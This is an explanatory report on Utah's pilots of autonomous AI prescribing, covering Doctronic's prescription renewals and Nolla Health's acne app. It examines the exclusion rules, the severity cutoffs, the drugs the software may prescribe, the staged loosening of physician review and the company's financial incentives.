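On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They complained that nobody had consulted them, and argued that clinicians use refills to check for side effects, new interactions and whether the dose still makes sense. They wrote that patients who keep refilling without that check may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

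Doctronic, by contrast, argued in a statement quoted by Medical Economics (2026) that renewing a blood pressure drug requires little clinical judgment when the patient has taken it for two years with no changes. The company added that such a patient may go without pills for weeks while waiting for an appointment. The American College of Physicians sided with the Board. In a joint letter to the Board's chair, it wrote that renewals are often more complex than they look, and objected to any AI approving them without a physician's review at the time.

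Over the five months of results, the AI escalated roughly one request in five and the physician agreed that it should have. That is a lot of exceptions for a task that Doctronic describes as routine, so the Board was right that many renewals need a doctor. But the AI did flag those cases, and a busy clinic working through refill requests might have approved some of them.

The Office and the Division refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day, their directors argued that a physician was reviewing every refill and that the program therefore already met the standard of care. They offered to review the pilot's data with the Board, and added in a footnote that the Board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

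The directors' main argument holds only for the first phase. The Board was more worried about AI making the decision without a doctor, which begins in the second phase, when a patient may have taken the drug for days before anyone reviews the case. The directors answered that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety first. That would be a reasonable answer if the standard were clear, but in Doctronic's contract it is not.

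Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the Medical Board, was still unhappy in July. Speaking only for himself in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), he summed up the state's message as "no, you don't have a say in it". The article also reported that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the program. The Medical Board was not unanimous, and State of Utah minutes show that one member, a Mr. Madsen, explained to his colleagues why he had not signed.

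### What the Office changed

At the same meeting, Smith raised the more specific problem that an AI can only be as good as the information it gets, and patients leave things out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy discussed this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has picked up. A full medical record can also show lab results, blood pressure, new diagnoses, and whether a doctor recently decided to stop the drug.

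The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or give them a free video visit before any renewal. It decided against this because many people have no regular doctor, including about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic urge patients to accept one of these options on their first or second visit, and note the reason if they refuse.

The Office defended this in part by arguing that clinicians often work with no more information. Utah pharmacists, for example, may give an emergency refill based on their own records alone. But such a refill covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, and is supposed to bridge a gap, while Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days more than once. The Office admitted that the comparison was incomplete and that missing records matter most in long-term illness.

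The Office also argued that the drug list already leaves out drugs that need routine lab monitoring. This defense is weaker because, in the same memo, the Office gives metformin and statins as examples of drugs for which lab results can inform a renewal, and Doctronic's list includes metformin and five statins.

The memo also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs:

- Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI should ask about bleeding, warning signs of a brain hemorrhage, recent use of painkillers such as aspirin, and planned procedures. A "yes" to any of these should send the case to a physician. The patient should also see a physician at about 90 days.
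- The AI should never renew a short course of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at 60 days and every three months afterwards.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

In its FAQ, the Office lists only two changes to the contract, the new rule for drug groups and the removal of the two drugs. Its slides for the Board also mention better rules on medical records, clearer terms on liability and a "clarification of process on certain drugs". The last item may refer to the rules above, but the slides do not give enough detail to tell how many of them Doctronic has to follow.

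### Mello's assessment

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who is also on the Office's list of advisers, offered a more balanced criticism in a March commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. She accepted that patients struggle to get appointments and that doctors who renew prescriptions by email usually do it unpaid. The pilot therefore deserved thoughtful analysis and "not dismissal out of hand", according to the abstract posted by Stanford.

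She gave the state credit for the physician reviews, the escalation rules and the ban on using patients' data for other purposes. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she objected that the public knew little about how well the system worked and that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. She also objected to the liability disclaimers in Doctronic's terms of service. A patient who no longer visits a doctor for renewals also loses a chance at preventive care, such as a screening test the doctor might have suggested.

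The state has since dealt with part of this by publishing results and beginning an independent review. In the May memo, the Office also told Doctronic to delete a clause stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop applying a damages cap, which could be as low as $200, to these renewals. The loss of preventive care is harder to fix because patients use the service to avoid a visit.

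Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted AI tool without the scrutiny it got at the start. Pavelle has said that Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. A good record with blood pressure pills would not show that the AI can safely renew insulin prescriptions.

### The end of the first year

Doctronic's twelve-month pilot began on 24 October 2025, when the last party signed the contract, but patients could not use the service until January. The pilot therefore ended in late October 2026, after less than ten months of use. In July, physicians were still reviewing every order, and ABC News reported that the company expected to move "soon" to fully automated refills.

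*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic and Legion among Utah's pilots on 9 October. The Office said on its FAQ page that it would have to decide on any continuation past October, but did not indicate what it would decide. The law allows two extensions, but Doctronic's contract provides for only one, of up to 12 months. If the relief lapsed while physicians were still approving every renewal, patients might notice little difference, but the state would lose the chance to learn from the pilot how the AI performs without a doctor's prior approval.

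The Office's 2026 report to the Utah Legislature, due before 30 November, is a public document. The useful details about Doctronic would be the number of renewals in each drug group, the results of the independent review and the decision on an extension.

### What renewals can show about first prescriptions

Some lessons from Doctronic's refill pilot apply to Nolla. The pilot tests whether an app can confirm a patient's identity, get an order to a pharmacy and refer difficult cases to a doctor. It has also shown that the Office will change a contract when critics find a real problem, as it did with flecainide and the drug groups.

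The medical results apply much less to Nolla's pilot. Because a clinician has already chosen the drug, the right answer to a renewal request is usually yes. If physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in the cases where they called the AI overly cautious, software that approved every request would have agreed with them about 74% of the time in Doctronic's first five months. The AI agreed with them 85% of the time, but most of that agreement is because most renewal requests should be approved.

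Nolla's software also makes the diagnosis, and a check for interactions and allergies would not catch a wrong one. The closest evidence from Doctronic is the 81% agreement on diagnosis in its urgent-care study, but that study tested different software on different conditions.

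## Nolla Health and how a patient moves through its app

Luis Wenus, Luis Ruben Soenksen and Sean Geiger launched Nolla Health in Norway in 2024, according to BeautyMatter's *Nolla Health Skin Health Platform Backed by $4.5 Million Seed Funding* (2025). Wenus is the chief executive. The company, whose legal name is Magic Health, Inc., started with two phone apps, one for treating acne and one for skin cancer screening.

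### The company before Utah

Nolla Health (2025) announced when it opened its American business in September 2025 that it had treated more than 50,000 patients in Norway in six months. It also claimed to have caught "thousands of serious skin conditions" and to have cut clinicians' time per patient tenfold. The company is the only source for these figures.

The first number is large for Norway, about one resident in 110. Nolla did not divide it between the two apps, so the "treated" patients may include people who only sent a picture of a mole. *Nolla Health Gets $4.5M To Bring AI-Powered Dermatology Care Model to US* (Ostertag, 2025) gives a weaker version of the second claim, that the software "flagged thousands of suspicious lesions for follow-up". Many flagged moles turn out to be harmless, and neither version gives a count of confirmed cancers.

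At the same time, Nolla announced a $4.5 million seed round, an early sale of shares to investors. The venture capital firm General Catalyst led the round, and SNÖ Ventures and Diede van Lamoen, a founder of the health technology company Commure, also invested. Nolla planned to spend the money on its US operations, clinicians and engineers, and apps for other conditions.

The American acne app cost $59 a month and was available in more than 40 states. Customers scanned their faces daily, and a clinician reviewed each treatment plan and prescribed without a live appointment. The service was legally ordinary telehealth, with AI doing some of the preparation.

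In August 2026, seven weeks before the Utah launch, Nolla Health (2026) announced that Zaid Fadul had joined its medical advisory board and that Michael Ednie and Michael Policastro would provide clinical oversight. Policastro is an emergency physician and toxicology expert. Ednie is chief medical officer of Bespoke Concierge MD, which Fadul founded and runs. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that Fadul is also one of the physicians overseeing the Utah pilot.

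Fadul therefore advises the company, speaks for it in the press and helps supervise its software, so he is not an independent check on Nolla. Startups often combine these roles, and a licensed physician has duties to patients that an ordinary executive does not. The company did not describe either of the two clinical overseers as a dermatologist, but it said dermatologists were among the outsiders who reviewed the program's design before the state authorized it.

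### From the download to the treatment plan

A patient in Utah first downloads Nolla Derm and subscribes for $4.99 a month. According to a company blog post reported by ABC News, the patient then verifies their identity, gives informed consent, fills in a questionnaire and takes a "quick five-angle face scan". Nolla estimates that getting from there to a treatment plan takes 10 to 15 minutes.

KSL reported that the questionnaire covers basic health information, including family history. The software can check the answers against its rules on whom it must turn away. Press accounts of these steps do not mention a check against pharmacy records, like the one Doctronic's AI runs through Surescripts before a renewal. If there is none, the software has to rely on what patients remember and choose to tell it.

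Nolla uses fixed inputs rather than an open conversation to decide on a prescription. PCWPlus' *Van, ahol már AI diagnosztizálja a beteget és írja fel a gyógyszert*, a Hungarian article that cites Nolla's program page, contrasts these inputs with the free text of a general-purpose chatbot. Fixed inputs make it much harder for a patient to talk the software into prescribing a drug, but a fact that the form doesn't cover may never reach the software.

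The patient then photographs their face for the scan. KSL described photographs in different lighting, while the company's post mentioned five angles, and the app may well require both. Side views show the cheeks and jaw, and a change of light can help distinguish a raised bump from a flat mark. The AI analyzes the images and maps the patient's skin. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the AI also checks for excess oil and produces an "acne severity score".

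The software does this part alone, and a mistake here affects every later step. A severity score is only useful if the spots are acne. The published descriptions explain how the app grades acne but not how it rules out rosacea or other conditions that look like acne, which is arguably harder.

The software uses the images and answers to select one of its preapproved treatment pathways. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that the software cannot write an open-ended prescription or make up a treatment. It can also prescribe nothing, and it refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor.

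### From the plan to the drug

Two physicians must independently approve the software's choice for each of the first 100 patients, so these patients are unlikely to get a prescription within the advertised 10 to 15 minutes. They may wait longer than customers of the older service, who needed only one clinician's review and, according to Ostertag, could get a prescription "within hours". Wenus's promise of personalized treatment "in minutes" becomes realistic in the second stage, when the software's decision takes effect before a physician sees it.

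The prescription then goes either to a local pharmacy or directly to the patient, KSL reported. In the second case, a mail-order pharmacy presumably ships the drug, since Nolla's software cannot dispense anything. Pharmacists must be told that an AI issued the prescription and be given a physician to contact, according to PCWPlus.

That notice matters more once physicians review cases only afterwards, because the pharmacist is then the only health professional who handles the order before the patient starts using the drug. A pharmacist can catch an allergy or a duplicate prescription, but is unlikely to notice a wrong diagnosis because the pharmacist has no photographs of the patient's face.

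### Check-ins and handovers

Patients check in weekly through the app. Fadul told KSL that patients who are doing well "keep moving along", while those who are not getting the results they want "get bumped up to one of our clinicians".

Topical drugs work slowly, so Nolla can learn more about side effects than about success from the first few check-ins. Learning about side effects early is still useful because irritation is a common reason people stop using a retinoid, and a dermatologist's patient might wait two or three months for a follow-up visit. Fadul did not say how many weeks a patient can go without improvement before the app must hand them over. If the handover depends on the patient complaining, the app could miss people who stop using the cream without saying so.

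After a handover, the clinician decides. Fadul's team handles any drug that is not topical, and he said licensed providers are available by telehealth around the clock. Patients can also message a physician through the app at any time, without waiting for the software to refer them and at no extra charge, according to the company's post.

### How much of a doctor the software replaces

Ostertag wrote that Nolla aims to deliver "end-to-end care". For uncomplicated cases from the second stage onward, it is partly accurate to call the product an end-to-end AI doctor. The software takes the history, examines the face, grades the acne, chooses a cream, orders it and follows up. A patient whose skin improves might never communicate with a clinician.

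The path is this short only because the state and Nolla have excluded difficult cases. The software may not treat severe acne or prescribe pills, and it must refer patients to a human if treatment fails. "End-to-end" therefore describes only one route through acne care, and many patients will need a doctor before their treatment is finished.

Unlike a doctor, the software also has no license that a board could revoke. Nolla Health's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service.

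Nolla Health's marketing used to emphasize the human side of care. In the App Store listing for its older product, *Nolla Acne*, the company promised treatment as if the customer "had a personal clinician" at their side at all times. It also claimed there that "medically, acne is a solved problem" and that the remaining difficulty is finding the right treatment for each person. That claim is too strong, because many people try several treatments before one works. Nolla built a handover to clinicians into its Utah service for those patients.

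### What is public about the models

Nolla says it builds its own AI models. Ostertag reported that the company trained its technology on more than a million dermatology cases covering 1,600 conditions, another figure that appears to come only from Nolla. Nolla had about 50,000 patients in Norway, so if the figure is correct, most of the cases probably came from elsewhere. The company has not named the source in its press releases.

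The total of a million cases does not show how many were acne. An even spread would be about 625 cases per condition, though real collections are never even. Covering many conditions could still help, because software trained on cases of rosacea and infected follicles is more likely to recognize when a patient does not have acne.

Nolla's releases also leave out how the parts of the system fit together. A trained model might read the photographs, and a fixed table might then match the severity score and the patient's answers to a cream. Alternatively, a second model might choose the cream from the permitted list. Both designs would fit the company's statement that the software cannot improvise. A reviewer could check a table line by line, but a second model would be harder to check because it might choose different creams for two patients with similar records.

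It would also be useful to know who labeled the training images, how many showed darker skin, and whether Nolla may update the models during the pilot. An update could change the software's behavior after physicians have finished checking the first 100 patients. These details would probably be in Schedule B of the agreement, unless Nolla had them removed as trade secrets.

### What $4.99 buys

The $4.99 Utah subscription and the $59 plan cover different things. The $59 plan included topical drugs shipped to the customer's home, according to Ostertag. The Utah subscription covers the app and messaging with physicians, and patients buy their drugs separately, as PCWPlus noted. A patient without insurance could easily spend more on a tube of tretinoin than on several months of the app.

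Prices for the clinician-reviewed service had also changed by the summer of 2026. The App Store listing for Nolla Health's older app showed a monthly plan at $29.99 and weekly plans at $3.99, $6.99 and $9.99, with no description of what each covered. The cheapest weekly plan comes to about $17 a month, more than three times the Utah price of $4.99. Nolla calls the Utah price a discounted rate, so it is a poor guide to the price after the pilot.

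At that price, the pilot almost certainly loses money at first. The first 100 patients together bring in $499 a month, and each new case takes two physicians' time. Even 500 subscribers would pay only about $2,500 a month. The early stages make more sense as an investment that lets Nolla gather evidence that its software can work with less physician time and say it was first. Fadul told KSL that the company is also exploring birth control, which it does not currently prescribe.

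### Whether Nolla earns more when it prescribes

Nolla's financial incentives depend on who sells the drug. Under the 2025 model, Nolla supplied custom compounded drugs, which a pharmacy mixes for a particular patient. The subscription included the drug, so the company had a reason to keep customers on treatment but no obvious reason to choose an expensive ingredient.

In Utah, a patient who uses a local pharmacy pays that pharmacy, and Nolla has no evident share in the sale. If a partner pharmacy ships the drug to the patient's home, it could pay Nolla a fee or a margin, and Nolla would then earn more by approving a prescription than by refusing one. It is unclear from the launch coverage whether Nolla receives such payments. Nolla's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to disclose business ties when it advertises a product to a patient, but a treatment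 plan that steers someone toward a partner pharmacy may not count as an advertisement.

A flat subscription is better than a fee per prescription, because the company collects the same $4.99 whether or not the software prescribes. But the company still has an incentive to prescribe, since someone who pays for an acne app and gets no treatment will probably cancel, while someone with a cream and a weekly check-in may stay for a year. If this incentive leads the software to prescribe too readily, the closed list of mild drugs limits the harm.

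Nolla has a stronger financial incentive to limit handovers to clinicians. Once physicians stop approving every case in advance, a patient who stays with the software costs Nolla very little, while a few minutes of a clinician's time can cost as much as months of that patient's subscription fees. Nolla therefore saves money whenever the software keeps a doubtful case that should have gone to a clinician. Reviewers who check only whether the prescribed cream was reasonable could miss these cases, because the same cream may be reasonable for a patient who should have seen a doctor three weeks earlier.

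## Which patients and drugs the AI may handle

Fixed rules limit which patients Nolla's software may keep for itself. In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists the people whom the software must block or hand to a clinician:

- anyone under 18
- anyone with severe or nodulocystic acne (the kind with deep, painful lumps), which the Office ties to an IGA score above 3.5
- anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding
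- anyone with a known contraindication, which is a condition or allergy that makes a drug unsafe for that person
- anyone with organ impairment, such as weak kidneys or a damaged liver

The Office introduces this list with "including", so the protocol attached to the agreement may contain further exclusions. The protocol is the version that binds Nolla.

### Why the state excludes these patients

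Doctors routinely prescribe the same creams to teenagers, so the age limit has little to do with the drugs. Intermountain Health's *Better access to treatment for acne* describes an online service that takes patients aged 12 to 64 in Utah and five other states, after a questionnaire and a phone call with a pharmacist. But minors generally need a parent's consent, which an app would have to verify, and acne in a young child can be a sign of a hormone disorder.

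Limiting the pilot to adults also makes diagnosis harder. Spots on a 16-year-old's face are nearly always acne, while rosacea usually starts after 30. The pilot's published exclusions, unlike Intermountain's, have no upper age limit. This is a gap because a bump on a 70-year-old's nose that does not heal could be skin cancer.

Severe acne forms lumps too deep for topical drugs to treat well, so a few months on the wrong treatment can leave permanent scars.

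Pregnancy matters mainly because of tretinoin, a chemical relative of isotretinoin. The skin absorbs very little of it, and studies of women who used it early in pregnancy have not established a higher rate of birth defects. But those studies are too small to rule out a modest risk, and acne treatment can usually wait, so doctors generally advise against topical retinoids in pregnancy. They often prescribe azelaic acid to pregnant patients, however. The exclusion is therefore broader than the drugs require, but a blanket rule removes one decision the software could get wrong. During breastfeeding, the milk probably contains very little drug, but a baby could swallow cream from the mother's skin.

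The most important contraindication on this drug list involves clindamycin. In rare cases the antibiotic causes severe bowel inflammation, so people who have had ulcerative colitis, Crohn's disease or colitis from an earlier antibiotic should not use it, even on the skin. Few patients would think to mention a bowel disease when asking for a face cream, so the questionnaire has to list these conditions by name.

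The rule on organ impairment is harder to explain, because so little of these drugs reaches the kidneys or liver. It makes more sense as a way to exclude people with complicated illnesses. For example, someone with a transplanted kidney takes drugs that can cause rashes resembling acne and make skin infections more likely, so a doctor should look at that patient's face.

Patients can also become ineligible after they start. In an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Alan Smith, the Medical Board's chair, said that when he sees people after six months, he often finds "that their medical history or situation has changed". He was criticizing Doctronic's renewals, but his point also applies to a year of acne treatment. A woman could truthfully pass the pregnancy check in October, start tretinoin and conceive in January. Nolla's weekly check-ins would be a good time to ask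 about pregnancy again.

### What a severity limit of 3.5 means

To score acne on the IGA, a doctor looks at the whole face and picks the description that fits best. Versions differ slightly in wording. One that the FDA has published for drug trials runs roughly as follows:

| Grade | Name | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | No blackheads, whiteheads or inflamed spots |
| 1 | Almost clear | A rare blackhead or whitehead, at most one small inflamed spot |
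| 2 | Mild | Some blackheads and whiteheads, a few inflamed spots, no deep lumps |
| 3 | Moderate | Up to many blackheads and whiteheads, some inflamed spots, at most one small deep lump |
| 4 | Severe | Up to many spots of both kinds, possibly a few deep lumps |

A single doctor cannot give a score of 3.5 on this scale. If Nolla's protocol uses whole grades, "above 3.5" means grade 4, and the cutoff does not exclude anyone with moderate acne.

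The decimal matters if the score is an average. If one doctor grades a patient's acne 3 and another grades it 4, the average is 3.5. That is not above 3.5, so the patient remains eligible even though one doctor called the acne severe.

Sunil did not report how the app's severity score relates to the IGA, but software can produce averages too. Image models often assign a probability to each grade, and a program can combine these into one number. If a model gave a face a 55% chance of grade 3 and a 45% chance of grade 4, the combined score would be 3.45, and the patient would get a cream despite a nearly even chance of having severe acne.

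A more cautious rule would send the patient to a clinician whenever the chance of severe acne exceeds, say, 10%. In the same two-grade example, that would put the cut-off at 3.1. Nolla would have to refer many more patients with moderate acne, which would take up significant clinician time, but scarring does more harm than an unnecessary referral.

Even a perfectly accurate IGA score would miss some people who need stronger treatment, because the scale measures current spots but not scars or distress. In its 2024 acne guideline, the American Academy of Dermatology recommends isotretinoin for severe acne and for acne that scars, causes a heavy psychological burden or has not responded to standard treatment. A patient with a moderate score and fresh scars could therefore be a candidate for isotretinoin, which the software is not allowed to prescribe. The questionnaire may cover scarring, but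 the Office's published exclusions do not mention it.

The scan also covers only the face. Acne often affects the back and chest, where it can be much worse.

### The three drugs the state names

The Office gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples of the "first-line, low-risk topical therapies" the AI can prescribe, so the protocol's closed list may include other drugs.

Tretinoin makes the cells lining a follicle shed more normally, so they are less likely to form a plug. In the first weeks it commonly causes redness, dryness and peeling, and the acne sometimes gets worse before it improves. It also makes skin burn more easily in the sun. Apart from possible risks in pregnancy, the main risk is that a patient starts with too strong a product or uses too much, gets raw, irritated skin and stops treatment. On darker skin, the irritation can leave dark marks for months.

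Azelaic acid has the fewest serious drawbacks of the three, and it can also fade the dark marks that acne leaves. It usually stings or itches at first. In rare cases it lightens the surrounding skin, which is more noticeable on dark skin.

Clindamycin stops the growth of the bacteria involved in acne and reduces inflammation. It irritates the skin less than tretinoin, so a patient or reviewing physician might see it as the easy choice. Its main risk is antibiotic resistance. When a patient uses clindamycin alone for months, it suppresses the susceptible bacteria while resistant ones multiply, and the treatment gradually stops working. Other skin bacteria, including staphylococci that can cause serious infections, may also become resistant, and patients can pass them on to other people.

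For this reason, the American Academy of Dermatology advises against using topical antibiotics alone for acne. It recommends combining them with benzoyl peroxide, which kills bacteria and to which they have not developed resistance. More generally, it recommends combining topical drugs that work in different ways.

The state's examples do not include benzoyl peroxide. That may not matter, because Nolla's list could include a gel that combines it with clindamycin, or its treatment plans could include benzoyl peroxide that patients buy themselves. The gel would be better, since some patients will skip the extra purchase and use the antibiotic alone. The protocol should at least block prescriptions for clindamycin alone and limit how long patients can refill it.

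Benzoyl peroxide bleaches towels and clothes. It can also break down some older tretinoin products, so patients who use both often have to apply one in the morning and the other at night. A reviewer should therefore check the software's instructions as well as its choice of drug.

### What patients can already buy without a prescription

Amazon One Medical, a clinic chain that treats acne online, lists adapalene and tretinoin as topical retinoids. American stores have sold 0.1% adapalene gel without a prescription since 2016, and trials have found it about as effective as low-strength tretinoin, with less irritation. Amazon One Medical also notes that azelaic acid comes in both over-the-counter and prescription strengths.

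Anyone can buy adapalene, a retinoid, at a supermarket. This supports the state's view that the drugs are mild, and leaves little reason to think it is too dangerous for software to recommend a retinoid. It also means the hard stops offer less protection than they seem to, because a pregnant woman whom the app turns away can buy adapalene the same day without being asked whether she is pregnant.

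But it also reduces the pilot's potential benefit. An adult with mild acne can already treat it without a doctor or an app, using adapalene and benzoyl peroxide, both of which the American Academy of Dermatology strongly recommends. Nolla can offer such a person a diagnosis, follow-up and a stronger product. Those can be worth paying for, especially for someone who has been using the wrong soap, but the service should be compared with well-chosen drugstore products as well as with a long wait for a dermatologist.

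Of the three named drugs, only clindamycin has no over-the-counter equivalent. It could also do the most harm to people outside the pilot if the software prescribed it too freely.

### Why the AI may not prescribe pills

The Office prohibits the AI from ordering oral systemic drugs, oral hormonal therapies or isotretinoin. Pills expose the whole body to a drug, so choosing one safely requires information a face scan cannot provide.

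Oral antibiotics for acne, mainly doxycycline and minocycline, can upset the stomach and promote resistance in gut and skin bacteria. They can also discolor a child's developing teeth if the mother takes them later in pregnancy. Minocycline occasionally causes liver damage or an autoimmune reaction. Dermatologists try to keep courses short, so someone has to decide when each patient should stop.

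Hormonal acne treatments have different dangers. Birth control pills that contain estrogen raise the risk of blood clots, particularly in smokers over 35, and are unsafe for some people with migraines or high blood pressure. Spironolactone, a blood pressure drug that also blocks male hormones, can raise potassium to dangerous levels in people with kidney disease and may harm a male fetus.

Isotretinoin requires the most supervision. Besides causing birth defects, it can raise blood fats and affect the liver, so doctors order blood tests. The federal safety program, iPLEDGE, requires prescribers to register and patients who could become pregnant to take repeated pregnancy tests, and Utah cannot waive those requirements.

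The wording of the prohibition creates two edge cases. Dermatology Times reported that Clear Health, another telehealth company, sells a made-to-order cream containing isotretinoin. The Office bars isotretinoin by name and doesn't limit the ban to pills, so on a literal reading Nolla's AI could not order such a cream. Clascoterone is a hormone-blocking cream, but the prohibition covers only oral hormonal therapies, so it would be permissible if the protocol listed it and the state considered it first-line and low-risk. Neither case is likely to matter much, but they show why the exact drug list is more useful than a description of its categories.

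### What a hard stop can catch

A hard stop is an if-then rule. If the patient answers yes to the question about pregnancy, the program does not prescribe, even if the rest of the case looks suitable. The Office calls for "deterministic" guardrails, meaning that the same answers always produce the same result. Testers can check such rules against every possible combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can run through in seconds.

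An image model, by contrast, has learned from examples to turn a photograph into a score, and different lighting or makeup can change that score. Testers can't try every possible photograph, so they have to estimate the error rate from a sample.

The pilot's severity limit applies a fixed cut-off to a score generated by the model. If the model gives a severe case a score below the cut-off, such as 3.2, the rule will always allow the patient into the pilot.

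As another safeguard, the software must give a case to a doctor if it cannot "confidently select a treatment", according to a Ground News summary that the Free Republic user Responsibility2nd (2026) reposted in *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*. This could catch blurry photographs and unusual faces, but it depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty. Image models can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, especially when a condition closely resembles the expected one.

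The strength of each hard stop therefore depends on where its information comes from:

| Exclusion | Likely source of information | How the rule could miss a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | Identity check | A teenager uses an older sibling's ID |
| Severe acne | Face scan | Makeup or poor light hides lumps, or the worst acne is on the back |
| Pregnant or breastfeeding | Patient's answer | The patient does not yet know that she is pregnant |
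| Contraindication | Patient's answer | The patient forgets an old illness or thinks it is irrelevant |
| Organ impairment | Patient's answer | Early kidney disease has caused no symptoms |

Patients may also lie. A patient who says she is breastfeeding and is refused tretinoin can guess why. If the app lets her start again, she can say she isn't. Nolla verifies each patient's identity, so it could easily compare the two attempts and send the second to a clinician.

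Utah requires zero missed hard stops before it loosens physician review, but physicians who read the same questionnaire as the software will miss most false answers too, because they see the same "no". Human doctors also get false answers from patients, but they can ask a follow-up question when they hear a patient hesitate.

### Three invented patients

The following patients are invented, and the protocol may contain rules that would change the details.

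Leah, a hypothetical 26-year-old patient, has blackheads on her forehead and a few red bumps on her chin, takes no drugs and is not pregnant. A dermatologist would probably grade her acne as 2. She passes every exclusion, and low-strength tretinoin would be a reasonable choice, perhaps with benzoyl peroxide. Utah and Nolla designed the pilot for patients like her. But if Leah also had irregular periods and new hair on her chin, a doctor might test her for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder that can cause acne. The cream would still be safe for her, and the software could correctly choose it without anyone noticing the disorder.

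Dana is 31, has the same kind of acne and is breastfeeding a four-month-old. She says so in the questionnaire, and the hard stop blocks the prescription. A doctor could still reasonably prescribe her azelaic acid. If the app hands her case to a clinician, she has a short wait. If it only shows a refusal, she has to know that she can message a physician herself. The Office writes that the system "blocks or escalates" such patients, which allows either outcome.

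Ruth is 44 and has rosacea, which she mistakes for adult acne. Her cheeks are red, with small bumps and pimples but no blackheads. Her face flushes when she drinks wine, and her eyelids are sometimes swollen. The Oregon drug review *Acne CU* lists alcohol among the triggers of rosacea and eyelid swelling among its possible symptoms. A doctor who asked about triggers and eyelid swelling would quickly suspect rosacea.

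None of the published hard stops would exclude Ruth. She is an adult, she is not pregnant, her organs are healthy, and an image model that mistakes her bumps for acne would probably score them as mild or moderate. The pilot covers only acne, so the software should refer her to a clinician, but it must first detect that her bumps are not acne.

If the AI mistakes Ruth's rosacea for acne, the result depends largely on which drug it happens to prescribe. Azelaic acid treats both conditions, so she might improve and never learn that the diagnosis was wrong. Tretinoin would be more likely to irritate her already sensitive skin, and the app might mistake the redness for the drug's normal side effects during the first weeks. In both cases, nobody would have asked about her eyes, which may need separate treatment.

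## How physician review loosens in three stages

A physician can still catch a mistake like Ruth's, but whether and when that happens depends on how far the pilot has advanced. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes three stages in its FAQ.

In stage 1, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must review and approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In stage 2, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out. In stage 3, which the Office calls "long-term operations", physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month. They must also immediately review every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

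If the stage 2 reviews cover every case, as press accounts suggest, each prescription gets two physician reviews in stage 1, one in stage 2 and an average of about 0.1 in stage 3. The number of routine reviews per prescription therefore falls by a factor of about 20 over the pilot.

The Office does not define "independent". The word probably means that each physician decides without deferring to the other. It can hardly mean that both are independent of Nolla, since Fadul, the company's adviser, helps oversee the pilot.

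### The conditions for moving to stage 2

Before the AI can prescribe without prior approval, physicians must have agreed with it in at least 95% of cases (a measure called concordance), with no missed hard stops. The Office requires both results to be sustained "across hundreds of cases" before the company can apply to advance.

The Office sets no minimum number of weeks for full supervision. It writes that pilots leave this stage "on evidence, not on schedule", which is sensible for a company with few patients. But a popular app could sign up 100 people in a few days, and acne creams take weeks to work. Nolla could then have all the agreement data it needs before anyone knows whether the first patients got better.

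"Hundreds of cases" is also hard to reconcile with Nolla's statement that the first stage covers 100 patients. One patient may account for several cases, for example if physicians count each refill or change of treatment. Or the Office may be counting cases from before the launch. Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, and ASCO AI in Oncology reported the company's claim that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations in real-world use.

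If the earlier cases count, Nolla had practically met the 95% target before treating its first pilot patient, and stage 1 would be little more than a final check. If they don't, 100 patients are too few unless each one counts several times.

Nolla must apply to move to the next stage, so it can be refused. For Doctronic's refill pilot, the Office states that it must approve such a move. For Nolla, the FAQ doesn't specify who approves the application or whether the approval must be in writing. The agreement with Nolla requires all parties to sign any amendment, so the company can't drop a stage or lower a target on its own.

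The Office has published no target for moving from stage 2 to stage 3. This is strange because stage 2 is the first time the AI works without a physician and so the best test of whether it can act alone.

### Where the press accounts differ

Reporters described the stages in several ways:

| Source | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Office's FAQ | Two physicians | Weekly review | Monthly sample of at least 10% |
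| ASCO AI in Oncology | One physician, 100 patients | Daily review, 500 patients | Weekly sample |
| KSL | Physicians, first 100 patients | About 500 more patients | Looser oversight |
| Sunil | Doctors, first 100 prescriptions | "First 500 prescriptions" | Sample |

The state's version should prevail on the number of physicians. The FAQ answer nominally covers both Nolla and Expect Fitness, the pelvic floor program, but Expect Fitness does not prescribe drugs, so the rule that two physicians must approve each prescription can only be about Nolla.

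The two schedules are compatible if the Office's is a minimum. A company that reviews its cases every day also meets a weekly requirement, and one that samples every week can meet a monthly one. Nolla may have promised more than the state requires. Patients would be better off with the company's schedule, but nothing in the FAQ indicates that Nolla has to follow it.

The patient numbers come from Nolla, and the FAQ neither confirms nor contradicts them. Stage 2 could end at the 500th patient overall, which would cover 400 people, or it could cover 500 more people and end at the 600th. Fadul's account supports the second reading, and he is in a good position to know. Counting prescriptions instead of patients could make a larger difference, because 100 prescriptions might come from only 50 people who each got two creams.

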